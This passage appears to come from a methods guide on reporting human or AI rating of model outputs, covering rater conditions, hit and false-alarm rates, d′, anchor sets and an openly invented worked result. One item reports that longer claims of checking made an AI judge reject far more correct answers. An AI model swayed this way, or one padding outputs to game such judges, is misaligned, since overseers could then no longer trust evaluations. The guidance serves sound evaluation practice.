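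- The time limit, the tools, and everything the raters saw with each output. In *Beyond Accuracy*, where AI models did the judging, longer accounts of how an answer had supposedly been checked raised one model's rejection of correct answers from 58% to 96%, although the answers and the evidence stayed the same.
- The order of the outputs, the dates of each round, and whether raters knew which policy they were judging.
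- The source of the gold labels, and how often independent labellers agreed.
- H and F for each policy, with the counts behind them, beside d′ and c. The formulas, the event that counts as a hit and any correction for rates of 0 or 1 belong here too.
- Any results from an anchor set or a reference judge, with standard errors that allow for chance in the choice of outputs. If there was no anchor set, the report should say so.

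With invented figures, the main result might read like this:

> Our raters judged 200 correct and 200 wrong outputs from the new policy, mixed with 200 correct and 200 wrong older outputs that an earlier panel had judged in March. Our raters' d′ was 0.9 on the new outputs (H = 0.77, F = 0.44) and 1.4 on the old ones (H = 0.76, F = 0.24). The earlier panel's d′ on the old outputs was 1.5 (H = 0.77, F = 0.23). The new outputs were harder for our raters to judge. Our raters also did slightly worse than the earlier panel on the old outputs, which explains about 0.1 of the total fall of 0.6 if the panels would have differed by the same amount on the new outputs.
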